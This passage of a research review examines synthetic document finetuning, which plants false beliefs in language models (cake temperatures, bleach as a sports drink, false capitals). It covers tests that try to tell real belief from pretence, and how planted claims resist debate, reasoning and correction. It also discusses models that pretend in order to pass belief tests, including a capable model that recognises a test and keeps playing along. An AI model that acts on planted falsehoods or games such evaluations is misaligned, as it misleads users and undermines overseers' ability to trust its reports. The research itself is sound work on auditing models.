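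In a qualitative comparison of ten prompt formats, models switched to the planted answer with only 10% false text on fill-in-the-blank prompts and true-or-false questions. They switched at 90% on multiple-choice questions and at 100% on direct questions. Churina and colleagues suggest that seeing the true answer among the options helped the models resist the false one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the direct questions listed no options and the models switched even later on those.

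The formats may also have failed in different ways. On the true-or-false question, the trained model failed to follow instructions: it started to describe the task instead of answering "true" or "false". This doesn't show which answer it preferred. Comparing the probabilities of the two words would have given a clearer result. In the example multiple-choice question, "puck" is listed first. If the true answer was always first, a preference for the first option could make the model look more resistant than it was.

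Across model sizes and mixtures, models tended to switch to the false answer most easily on the same few questions, and repeatedly kept the true answer on others. They readily changed their answer about the fastest animal, but not about the name for a doctor who performs operations. Churina and colleagues think common, concrete facts are easier to overwrite than specialised ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that SDF has the most trouble planting claims that contradict basic knowledge.

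The planted answers may explain the difference. The false answer for the fastest animal was a tiger, which is also a fast animal, and training had to replace only a one-word answer. An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with a large body of physics. A familiar fact may be easy to overwrite if the planted answer is similar to the true one and little else depends on the fact. To test this, researchers could plant both a close and a distant falsehood about the same fact.

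### How far do the results extend?

Training on enough consistent false text makes models choose the planted answers. This is the best-supported result, as it appears in several families of models, with different documents, tests and training methods. Most of the more detailed findings are based on a much narrower range of evidence.

Generative Distinguish scores fell as claims became less plausible, but this was measured on 12 claims in three classes. If plausibility made no difference, the three class averages would still fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Repeating the tests on more models helps to rule out that the pattern is specific to one model, but it could still be specific to these 12 claims. Slocum and colleagues' study of 24 claims makes the pattern more credible, although most of its experiments used a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

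Wang and colleagues found no sign that more capable models resist SDF. They planted the egregious claims in Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several GPT models, and a series of models that differed only in size. Scores on MCQ Distinguish and Generative Distinguish stayed level or rose with capability. Slocum and colleagues also report that SDF becomes more effective as models get larger.

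The GPT results are harder to interpret because OpenAI's finetuning service could train models only on the assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore used training examples in which the user sends a tag and the assistant replies with an entire document. This planted the claims more strongly but did more damage to the models' other abilities. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues warn that more advanced models may be able to recover the truth.

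None of the three studies used a matched control in its direct-question tests. This matters less for egregious claims, because forgetting could move the rate at which a model chooses the falsehood from near zero towards 50%, but it wouldn't normally make the model prefer the falsehood, let alone assert it in its own words. It is harder to rule out that a model picks the planted phrase on a choice test because the phrase is familiar. A matched control would be much more useful for plausible claims, where the baseline rate is often already high.

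Training may also change a model's answers to direct questions without changing its answers to loosely related ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment changed on closely related questions but not on loosely related ones. These subjects are disputed rather than plainly false, so the result doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that planted claims can affect indirect reasoning.

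### Does later correction reverse the choices?

Training on something unrelated doesn't seem to remove a planted belief. Wang and colleagues trained their finetuned models further on worked solutions to math problems and found no decrease in belief. The models trained on invented facts, described earlier, retained much less, but they were trained on only ten sentences about each fact, while Wang and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents.

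Training on documents that state the truth could have a very different effect, but there is little evidence. The conference abstract of *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data among its measures, but adds that the team is still looking for ways to reverse the changes. Churina and colleagues likewise leave reversal to future work. Their mixtures of true and false text don't show whether later training on true text would reverse false beliefs, because the models were trained on both in the same run.

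The closest evidence on correcting a planted falsehood comes from the models that still accepted an old invented fact after learning its replacement. If correction works the same way, a model could go back to giving the correct temperature, 350°F, and still accept the planted one, 450°F, when someone suggests it.

A forced-choice test could also make the correction look more complete than it was. Suppose the cake model's margin starts at −6.8, rises to +2.0 after the false documents, and falls to −1.0 after truthful ones. The model now chooses the true answer again, so a test that records only its choice would show a full reversal. But the truthful documents undid only 3.0 of the 8.8 units that the false ones had added to the margin.

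Even a full return to −6.8 wouldn't prove that the planted claim had left the weights. Researchers could check by training the corrected model on a small number of the false documents again, and doing the same with a copy that had never seen them. If the corrected model switched to 450°F after far fewer documents than the copy, some effect of the original training must have survived the correction. A second copy, trained on matched truthful documents before the false ones, would show whether earlier training on the same kind of text had made the model learn from it faster.

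## How can a belief be told from playing along?

A model can get a perfect score on all four of Wang and colleagues' belief tests without finetuning if it is instructed in its prompt to pretend. The researcher who planted the claim that honey spoils quickly, in the informal 2025 replication described earlier, found this while comparing finetuning with prompting. The score is a clear false positive, because the prompt describes the claim as false.

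### A prompt that beat finetuning

The researcher finetuned Llama 3.3 70B with three passes over 10,000 synthetic documents. The documents said that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, though the sugar actually helps preserve it. The finetuned model scored between 48% and 78%, depending on the test. These scores roughly match Wang and colleagues' results for egregious claims after a similar amount of training.

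For comparison, the researcher stated the claim in the system prompt without changing the model's weights. The model then did badly on every test except MCQ Knowledge. The next version added ten examples to the prompt, each with some other false claim, a question about it and an answer that accepted the claim. When the claims were common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model improved significantly on Open-Ended Belief but hardly at all on MCQ Distinguish. When the claims were absurd, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first US president, the prompted model scored higher than the finetuned one on all four tests.

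People wouldn't name Tocqueville by accident, as they might repeat a misconception, so the absurd examples worked much like an instruction to pretend. The researcher then gave the model only the instruction, telling it to "pretend that the following false fact is true" and to answer every question accordingly. The model scored 100% on all four tests.

It also passed two of Wang and colleagues' stress tests. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also warned that the model had just been finetuned on something false, and when the prompt stated the true fact. Ranking these models by score would therefore put the one that was pretending first. The experiment covered only a couple of claims, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

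### Could training teach a model to pretend?

One reply is that the tests are meant for models that haven't been told to pretend. The replication compares them to a pregnancy test, which works well when people use it as intended, even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to a urine sample. The researcher accepts this reply for models whose beliefs nobody has tried to change.

The difference between belief and pretence matters to researchers who use the tests to develop better ways of planting beliefs. If one training method makes a model believe a claim and another makes it pretend to, the second may well score higher. Models sometimes treat a flat statement of something implausible as an invitation to role-play. Training on thousands of documents that assert an implausible claim might have a similar effect, and the model would then pretend when researchers asked it plain questions.

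Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend to hold a false belief. They used invented conversations in which the system prompt described the false world, labelled it false and instructed the model to pretend it was true, and the assistant then asserted the planted claim. When they removed the system prompt and questioned the model normally, it showed no sign of the planted belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays roles but not how it ordinarily answers.

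If pretence stays tied to an instruction in this way, it can't explain how SDF models answer plain questions. But the result may instead be due to the false story already being in the system prompt. The model could predict the assistant's replies from the prompt, so training would have done little to store the claim in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger also trained on text with the false fact in the prompt, but without an instruction to pretend. When they kept each change to the weights small, the model acted on a false fact only if the prompt contained it. Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the training on the same conversations, with the false story in the prompt but no instruction to pretend.

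Training on documents gave a less clear result. When Slocum and colleagues put the false story and the instruction to pretend at the top of each synthetic document, egregious claims didn't take hold, but more plausible ones did to some extent. Labeling the documents as false weakened only the egregious claims, even when the documents were labeled as coming from "Makebelievistan". The models easily recognized the labeled documents as false when asked directly, so they had absorbed claims from text they could have identified as unreliable.

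A model might also learn to pretend whenever a certain topic comes up, without being told to. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that finetuning doesn't remove the basic problem of working out what a model believes or why it acts as it does.

One of their experiments suggests a simple check. They gave Google's Gemini prompts from MASK, a test of honesty that casts the model in roles such as a secret agent guarding classified documents. After the model answered in character, they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It almost always dropped the role and said it was Gemini.

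When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, the effect was much harder to undo than when they asked it to pretend to be Qwen or to play much less plausible characters. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless they presented convincing evidence against it or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. They conclude that being told it was Qwen had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

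The same check would work for the cake model. A tester could tell it that any role-play is over and ask again how hot the oven should be. A switch to 350°F would be good evidence that the model had been playing along. A repeated answer of 450°F would be weaker evidence of belief, because a model that learned a role through training may not recognize it as one.

### When acting on the claim would cause harm

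The replication's author also proposed exposing pretence by testing whether the model will act on the false claim when doing so could hurt someone. Developers train models to avoid harming users, so a model that is only playing along might refuse. A model that believed the claim would see no harm in acting on it.

To test this, the researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe that bleach is a good sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. The questions came from imaginary users who were about to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be obvious, because Llama would play along if the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was unclear.

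None of the models recommended bleach often. The highest score was 20%, and it came from the model with the pretend prompt, although the researcher had expected the finetuned model to score highest and the rest to score low. The researcher considered three explanations:

- No model could score well on this test. The researcher rejected this because Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it does take to be a sports drink.
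- SDF doesn't produce real beliefs.
- The finetuning was too weak. The researcher thought this most likely, since Wang and colleagues had used four times as many documents.

A commenter with experience of SDF supported the last explanation because the bleach model also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish. The commenter guessed that the problem lay in the documents. Claude had declined to write them, so the researcher had used Qwen, and some of Qwen's documents may have left the claim out or contradicted it later. If so, the model had never learned the claim, and the test couldn't show whether it believed the claim or was playing along.

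The test also requires a model to be nearly certain of the planted belief. Suppose a model counts a good drink recommendation as a gain of 1 and a poisoning as a loss of 1,000, and assigns probability q to bleach being safe. It should recommend bleach only if q is greater than 1,000 × (1 − q), which requires q to be above about 0.999, or a margin of about 6.9 between the planted and true answers. A model with a margin of 3 would think bleach 95% likely to be safe and would still be right to warn the user. Refusing to recommend bleach therefore doesn't show that the model was only pretending to believe it was safe.

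Harm also doesn't always stop a model from role-playing. The researcher later gave DeepSeek's R1 a fictional scenario in which it was supposed to be Claude. R1 produced harmful replies even though its reasoning noted that the setting was fictional. By contrast, the model trained on documents about what "Qwen3" believes, described in the first section, acted on its claim much less when doing so would hurt the user. The method may work for only some models.

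The commenter suggested planting a claim that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with something else. For example, researchers could teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Neither the documents nor the questions would need to mention a substance that models have learned to warn about. Researchers should first confirm that the model gives the planted answer to ordinary questions. Otherwise, a refusal could again mean that the training had failed.

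### Warnings, critiques and debates

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models' answers more directly by telling each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed, using common sense and first principles. After this, the SDF models gave the planted answer only slightly less often, while models that had the claim in their system prompt gave it much less often.

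They also tried a pretend prompt, which gave the model the full description of the false world. The prompted model scored well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They take this as a sign that SDF models aren't simply pretending.

In the replication, however, the pretend prompt still worked after a similar warning. The wording may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues told the model to say what it really believed, so an obedient model would stop pretending. The replication describes its warning only as a statement that the model was finetuned on something false, which would not stop an obedient model from pretending. Slocum and colleagues' result thus shows that one instruction can cancel another, but a pretence learned through training might respond differently.

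In another experiment, the models read a text written as if the planted claim were true and were asked what was wrong with it. SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the model trained on the false law of gravity recognized the error when it had to judge the claim.

In the toughest challenge, a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions caused by the planted claim and tried to talk the model out of it. Models with the claim in their prompt often abandoned it, but SDF models mostly kept asserting it and often tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the false story. Here too, some egregious claims were less robust.

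Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, which could hide some of the effect of these challenges. Suppose a model gives 80 planted answers and 20 true ones before a debate, then 40 planted, 10 true and 50 ambiguous ones afterwards. The score is 80% both times, even though the model now asserts the planted claim half as often. Reporting the share of ambiguous answers would solve this problem.

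They also tested whether giving a model information about SDF would make the method less effective. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article before planting the claims. For another set, they put the article in the prompt after planting the claims. Neither change made the models less likely to give the planted answers. But the article didn't identify the false claims, so a model would still have had to work out which ones they were.

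### Does longer reasoning uncover the truth?

Longer reasoning might expose a model that is only playing along, or one that believes the claim but can discover that it conflicts with other facts. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They planted six claims in it: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. To lengthen its reasoning, they asked it for more steps, asked it for deeper analysis, asked it to imagine thinking for up to a full working day, or enforced an exact number of tokens. In each case, they also told it to question how reliable its knowledge was.

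None of these methods consistently reduced the rate of planted answers. In one transcript about cakes, the model discussed both temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but still chose 450°F. The model switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually to the true answer for egregious claims and to the false answer for more plausible ones.

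Longer reasoning made little difference for Qwen3-32B, even when Slocum and colleagues gave it descriptions of both the true and false versions. This is a little surprising, since Wang and colleagues found that models recovered the true fact more often when they could reason about their beliefs. Reasoning may help mainly when the model has a description of the truth to consider, but that would not explain this result, because Qwen3-32B had one.

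The experiment also couldn't test very long reasoning, because after about 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that models haven't been trained to question their own firm beliefs. A model trained to do that might recover the truth from the same weights. A model's failure to find the truth by reasoning therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

### Training the model to tell planted claims from true ones

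Fabien Roger, who worked on both the Wang and colleagues study and the later one with Sutradhar, proposed a stricter test in an online comment. Researchers would plant 100 false facts in a model, train it to tell 50 of them from true facts, and check whether it can then tell the other 50 from true facts. Roger considers the existing tests decent evidence about the fairly weak models in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but wouldn't trust them for powerful models that understand their own situation. Such a model could recognize that a challenge is part of a test and keep pretending to believe the planted fact.

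Training makes it harder for a model to play along, because feedback on every answer strongly rewards using anything that helps it spot the planted claims. Roger thinks even a few examples with feedback are very effective at getting a model to actually try.

The idea comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested models that seemed to have forgotten a set of facts by retraining them on some of the facts and testing them on the rest. If the facts are unrelated, the retraining can't supply the missing ones, so the model must still have had them. The measure of success is

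recovery rate = accuracy of the "unlearned" model on the remaining facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining

Recovery rates were above 88% for knowledge from the models' original training. The methods had mostly hidden the information without removing it. An SDF model could likewise keep the true oven temperature in its weights but not use it.

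Roger's comment leaves most of the design open. The test could run as follows:

1. Plant 100 unrelated false claims in one model, along with 100 true claims that it didn't know before, using the same kind of synthetic documents for both.
2. Train the model to label 50 of the false claims as false and 50 of the true ones as true.
3. Have it label the remaining 100 claims, without feedback.

If the training used only pairs such as 450°F and 350°F, with the planted answer always wrong, a model that sincerely believed every planted claim could get a perfect score by learning to choose the opposite of what it believed. Including true claims prevents this, because a model that did the same with single claims would also label the true ones as false.

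Planting the true claims in the same way matters because synthetic documents have a recognizable style, with many expressions of surprise. If only the false claims came from such documents, the model could learn to label anything associated with that style as false.

High accuracy on the remaining claims would mean the planting had failed Roger's standard, because the model could still tell falsehoods from truths. It wouldn't prove the model had been pretending all along. A person may sincerely believe something and still learn to spot the error after seeing 50 similar ones corrected. The model might also have learned to notice that false claims fit less well with the rest of its knowledge, without having doubted them before.

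Accuracy near 50% would be strong evidence that the model wasn't just playing along, if the training in step 2 was good enough. Researchers could check this by giving the same training to a copy of the model without the planted falsehoods. If the copy can't tell the claims apart either, the test is too hard. With 100 remaining claims, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a score of 50% couldn't rule out a slight ability to tell the claims apart.

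The models taught false facts in the unlearning study failed this standard, and Roger expected the models in Wang and colleagues' study to fail it too. A planted claim can therefore survive a warning or a debate even when the model could, after a little training, tell it from the truth.

### Beliefs supplied by the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned SDF raises the same problem in another form. They trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked slot in its prompt, and counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts left out of training, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

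The larger Qwen3.6-27B behaved differently. About 90% of its answers relied on the facts, but at most 20% did so without mentioning the prompt. It was mostly going along with the prompt and saying so. A forced-choice probe that records only the chosen option would miss this difference.

Sutradhar and Roger then tested how well the beliefs held up in conversation. They asked the model whether the false fact was accurate. Whatever it said, they replied that reliable sources disagreed and asked it to reconsider. They then said they had checked authoritative references and told it to correct itself. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the fact at both the start and the end. They ran this test on three versions of Qwen3-8B, using 80 facts and four conversations for each.

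| Model, with the false fact in its prompt | Conversations in which it held on to the fact |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% |
| After prompt-conditioned SDF | 47% |
| After further training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt | 55% |

Training thus made models much less likely to abandon a fact given in the prompt. But models finetuned on a single fact with ordinary SDF kept to theirs even more often. They also did better on questions that assumed the truth. For example, one false fact placed New York City in the Himalayas, and the question was about the best ferries for seeing its skyline from the water.

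The extra reward raised the score in the push-back conversations but slightly lowered it on the questions that assumed the truth. The differences are small and may partly be due to chance, but the reward may have made the model more likely to defend the fact when challenged without making it believe the fact more firmly.

### Does resistance to challenge show belief?

Belief, as used here, includes resisting a challenge, because a tendency that disappears at the first objection isn't stable. That resistance can come from training and still be part of a belief, since a model's true beliefs come from training too. But training can also make a model stick to an answer for other reasons, such as a general habit of never backing down.

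Different challenges should affect these tendencies differently. The predictions below are rough, but they show why one kind of challenge isn't enough.

| What lies behind the planted answer | User insists it is wrong, without evidence | User gives good evidence against it | User says the role-play is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mostly keeps it | Becomes less sure | Keeps it |
| Pretence on instruction | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
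| Habit of agreeing with the user | Drops it | Drops it | May drop it |
| Habit of never backing down | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The push-back conversations belong in the first column of challenges, since the user mentions references but never shows them. A model that gives in there could be acting out of politeness as easily as doubt. The debates with Claude are closer to the second column, and SDF models usually kept asserting the false claim in those as well. That rules out a simple habit of agreeing, but the models could either firmly believe the claim or just be stubborn.

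Models were most likely to abandon egregious claims under scrutiny. That should happen if they believe the claims, because more of what the model has learned contradicts the egregious ones, whereas a habit of never backing down should protect every claim equally. But egregious claims are also harder to plant, so the models may have held them less firmly. Researchers could test this by comparing plausible and egregious claims that had the same margin before the challenge. If models still abandoned the egregious ones more often, they would be responding to the evidence and not just to how strongly they had learned each claim.

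The same debate should also cover true facts. If a model gives up true facts in 30% of debates and planted claims in 35%, it holds the two almost equally firmly. If it instead gives up planted claims in only 5%, the documents have probably taught it to defend those claims, so its resistance is weaker evidence of belief. Training a matched control on truthful synthetic documents would show how much such documents change a model's willingness to back down.

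## Do the model's decisions follow its choices on direct questions?

If a planted claim affects what a model does as well as what it answers, a model that has learned to answer 450°F should also write a recipe that calls for 450°F. Tian and Rizoiu found that their models preferred the planted answer on nearly every direct question but seldom acted on it in a simple game. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted claims often carried over into recipes, code and estimates. The two studies used different documents, models and tasks, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

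### A guessing game with a fixed rule

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and had them play Guess the Capital. Each trained model answers yes-or-no questions from memory, without seeing the board or being told that its answers feed into a decision. A short program then uses those answers to pick a city. The program's rule never changes, so a different pick on the same board can only come from different answers.

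1. The board holds eight city cards in random order: the true capital, the planted capital and six other capitals.
2. Each card has a code of seven digits, all 0 or 1. Any two codes differ in exactly four places.
3. The model gets seven questions, one for each digit. Each question asks whether the country's capital is one of the four cities with a 1 in that place.
4. The researchers also ask about the other four cities and subtract, which cancels any constant preference for "true" or "false".
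5. The program writes 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, then picks the card whose code differs from the answers in the fewest places. If cards tie, it picks the one that best fits the model's probabilities.

In step 4, let ℓ(S) be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" for a group of cities S, and let S′ be the other four cities. The probability of a yes is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−½ [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)]))

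If ℓ(S) is 2.0 and ℓ(S′) is 3.0, p is 0.38 and the program writes 0.

One wrong answer can't change the pick, because the answers then differ from the right card in one place and from every other card in at least three.

### One board, worked through

The codes on the following board for France are made up, but they satisfy the four-place rule. The last three columns give the number of places in which each code differs from each of three possible sets of answers.

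| Card | Code | Answers 1110101 | Answers 1100111 | Answers 1101101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1010101 | **1** | 3 | 3 |
| Berlin (planted) | 1100110 | 3 | **1** | 3 |
| Athens | 1101001 | 3 | 3 | **1** |
| Madrid | 0110011 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Oslo | 0111100 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Vienna | 0001111 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Lisbon | 1011010 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rome | 0000000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The codes for Paris and Berlin differ only in places 2, 3, 6 and 7, so only those four questions can distinguish the two cities. A model that always answers as if Paris were the capital produces 1010101.

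When the model answers 1110101, it chooses Berlin only on question 2, and the program still picks Paris. When it answers 1100111, it chooses Berlin on questions 2, 3 and 6, and the program picks Berlin.

The answers 1101101 match Berlin on two of the four questions and Paris on the other two. The model also answered question 4 wrongly, since neither Paris nor Berlin is in the group it asks about. The program picks Athens, although the training never linked Athens to France. A planted claim can therefore cause a wrong decision that seems unrelated to it.

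### What the eight models chose

The main experiment added 1,000 statements about each target country to the training text. In the matched control, the same statements named the true capital. The table gives averages over five training runs per model.

| Model | Planted answer on direct questions, false training | Planted card, control | Planted card, false training | True card, control | True card, false training |
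|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
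| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

On direct questions, the falsely trained models preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, false training raised the share of planted picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 points over the control and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's share of planted picks rose by 2.4 points, but the standard deviation between falsely trained runs was 3.4 points.

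Tian and Rizoiu call the mismatch between direct answers and decisions an "audit gap". To find where it begins, they gave the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B models tests increasingly similar to the game. The models preferred the planted capital to the true one in 100% of direct comparisons, and chose it 94.5% of the time from all eight capitals. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two cities, they favored the planted side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. Most of the gap appears when the question changes from naming a capital to judging whether it belongs to a group.

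The program's rule widens the gap further. Suppose a model sides with the planted capital on each of the four separating questions with probability q, independently. The probability that it does so at least three times is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

The formula gives 21% for q = 0.424 and 7% for q = 0.28. These nearly match the rates of planted picks in the table, although the formula ignores ties and mistakes on the other three questions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it gives about 3% and 1%, somewhat below the observed 5.6% and 1.6%, perhaps because errors about the same country tend to occur together. A rule that corrects occasional errors also suppresses any lean that stays below one half. The game's design therefore partly explains the low rate of planted picks, and a decision that depended on a single answer would have shown a larger effect.

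False training lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on the separating questions from 68.7% to 54.7% but slightly raised it on the others, from 73.1% to 76.2%. A planted capital should have this effect, which also explains the extra picks of unrelated cities. In a separate run with fewer false statements, Gemma got worse on both kinds of question, and the planted card made up about a quarter of its wrong picks after either kind of training. Much of Gemma's loss therefore looks like a general decline in answering such questions.

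### When the direct answer is correct but the decision shifts

A model can also give the true answer to a direct question and still make more decisions that fit the false one. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with the count of switches described earlier, which they corrected for accidental disagreement between two truthful models. Let A and B be the truthful models, P the falsely trained one, and T(X, Y) the share of boards on which X leads to the true card and Y to the planted one. The excess is

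T(A, P) − ½ [T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

After 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital on direct questions in 15 of 33 cases. On the 375 boards for those cases, 26 picks changed from true to planted, compared with an average of three between the truthful models, an excess of 23 boards or 6.1 percentage points. In the 18 cases where the model preferred the planted capital, the excess was 6.6 points. This model's direct choices therefore barely indicated which planted facts affected its decisions.

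The margins described earlier explain why. The cases that passed ended up at −0.15 per token and the cases that failed at +0.30. Passing by so little is weak evidence that the training had no effect. But the margin didn't reliably predict the change in decisions. Its rank correlation with the excess ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, doses and runs. Each correlation used only 11 countries, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

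A model's written answer can also contradict its scores. In runs with 128 false statements per country, Llama-3.1-8B asserted the planted capital in 17 replies to questions asking for a city. In 10 of those replies, the true capital had the higher log-probability per token. This mismatch also occurred five times with Gemma and once with Qwen2.5-1.5B. No model asserted the true capital when the planted one scored higher.

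The wording of the reply may explain some of these cases. A score for "Paris" applies to one point in the text, but a model that first writes "The capital of France is" is then completing the kind of sentence it was trained on. Llama named the planted capital for 11 of 12 countries when the researchers asked for a factual sentence, but for six when they asked for only the city.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to correct the planted capitals. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false statements that replaced the true ones, then on true statements. Afterwards the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing at random. Models that were first trained on true statements and then given the same correction scored 88.4% in the game.

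The corrected models had apparently lost the ability to answer the decision questions, so their failures don't show that they still believed in the false capitals. Their decisions led to the planted card on only 25 of 825 boards. When the true and planted capitals were in the same group, so that either belief would give the right answer, the models were right 39.1% of the time. In another experiment, which kept the true statements and put the false ones beside them, most of the decisions recovered.

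### A number fades while the story stays

The Facebook posts in the bushfire experiment, described earlier, said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, the police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text in which excerpts from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Across the three runs, 15 of 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson, far more than in either control group. Thirteen of those 15 were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson.

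Only seven of the 15 reported 183 arrests, while others reported 13 or 133. A forced-choice probe that offers 24 and 183 would therefore miss much of what the models learned from the posts.

The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out which part of the posts led the model to learn the story. They collected 12 answers for each combination, from three training runs.

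| Wording in training | Number in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People charged over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| People arrested for arson | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| People charged over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 | 5 |
| People arrested for arson | 183 | 8 | 5 |

Models trained on the text learned the false story from the wording alone, even when it appeared beside the correct number. They sometimes wrote that 24 people had been arrested for arson. A probe for this claim would need separate pairs of options for the number and the legal status.

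The models also gave 183 less often with more training. In the experiment with the real posts, they gave it in 22 of 48 replies at an early stage and in three at the end. Fifteen of the early replies had changed to 133. But errors on the two thresholds, 50 and 100, rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Errors also rose with neutral training over the same period, from 55 to 68, so the posts alone can't explain the increase.

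### Planted claims that did carry over

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models use a planted claim in situations that don't ask about it. They gave the models three kinds of task, illustrated here with the cake claim:

- *Downstream tasks* require practical work in which the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- *Causal implications* are questions about a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures.
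- *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations that depend on the claim through several steps. For example, hotter ovens wear out sooner, which raises a bakery's maintenance budget.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers skipped ambiguous responses.

After SDF, Llama 3.3 70B often used the planted claims in all three kinds of task, though it used egregious claims less often in the downstream tasks. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, models trained on the false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models with directly edited weights did poorly on all three kinds of task.

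These results are harder to explain as repetition of a memorized sentence, but they don't show that the claim was stored in the weights. Models that had the claim only in their system prompt also used it in the tasks. Those models often gave it up when challenged, so a model can use a claim in a task without maintaining it under pressure.

A model may also score higher on these tests because it brings up the planted topic too readily. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that a drug called Relyvrio had strong trial results and unanimous approval from regulators. When they asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as an example. Even with the tag and the added web pages, the final models mentioned their planted topics somewhat more often than the original model. In an oven task, a model with this habit would be more likely to write 450°F.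 A matched control trained on truthful documents about cakes would show how much the habit contributes to the score.

### Documents, model size or task?

Tian and Rizoiu's recipe for the small Qwen models uses 1,000 statements of 8 to 20 tokens each, or at most 20,000 tokens about a country, while Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each claim. But adding more statements didn't close the gap between the models' decisions and their direct answers. When Tian and Rizoiu raised the number of statements to 4,000 for six models, planted picks exceeded the control by 4.5 to 17.2 points, while the planted answer won at least 98.1% of direct comparisons.

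The variety of the training text probably matters more. The capital statements repeatedly used the same five sentence templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents were of many types and described consequences of the claim. In their diversity experiment, described earlier, more varied documents improved indirect use of the claim but hardly changed direct answers. Changing the documents alone therefore produced a similar gap between direct and indirect measures. Varied documents may build broader connections, or they may just cover more of the situations in the test. For example, a document about running a bakery could already mention that hot ovens need more maintenance.

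The false training text for the small Qwen models also included 465 true statements about each target country. Tian and Rizoiu removed these statements in a single run at each of two model sizes. Transitions from the true card to the planted card still exceeded accidental disagreement by only 4.2 and 1.5 points, so the true statements can't be the main explanation.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Most of the models in the game had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, while Slocum and colleagues used 70 billion. If larger models applied claims to their decisions more easily, the effect in the game should grow with size. But within the Qwen2.5 family it shrank, from 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.1 at 3 billion.

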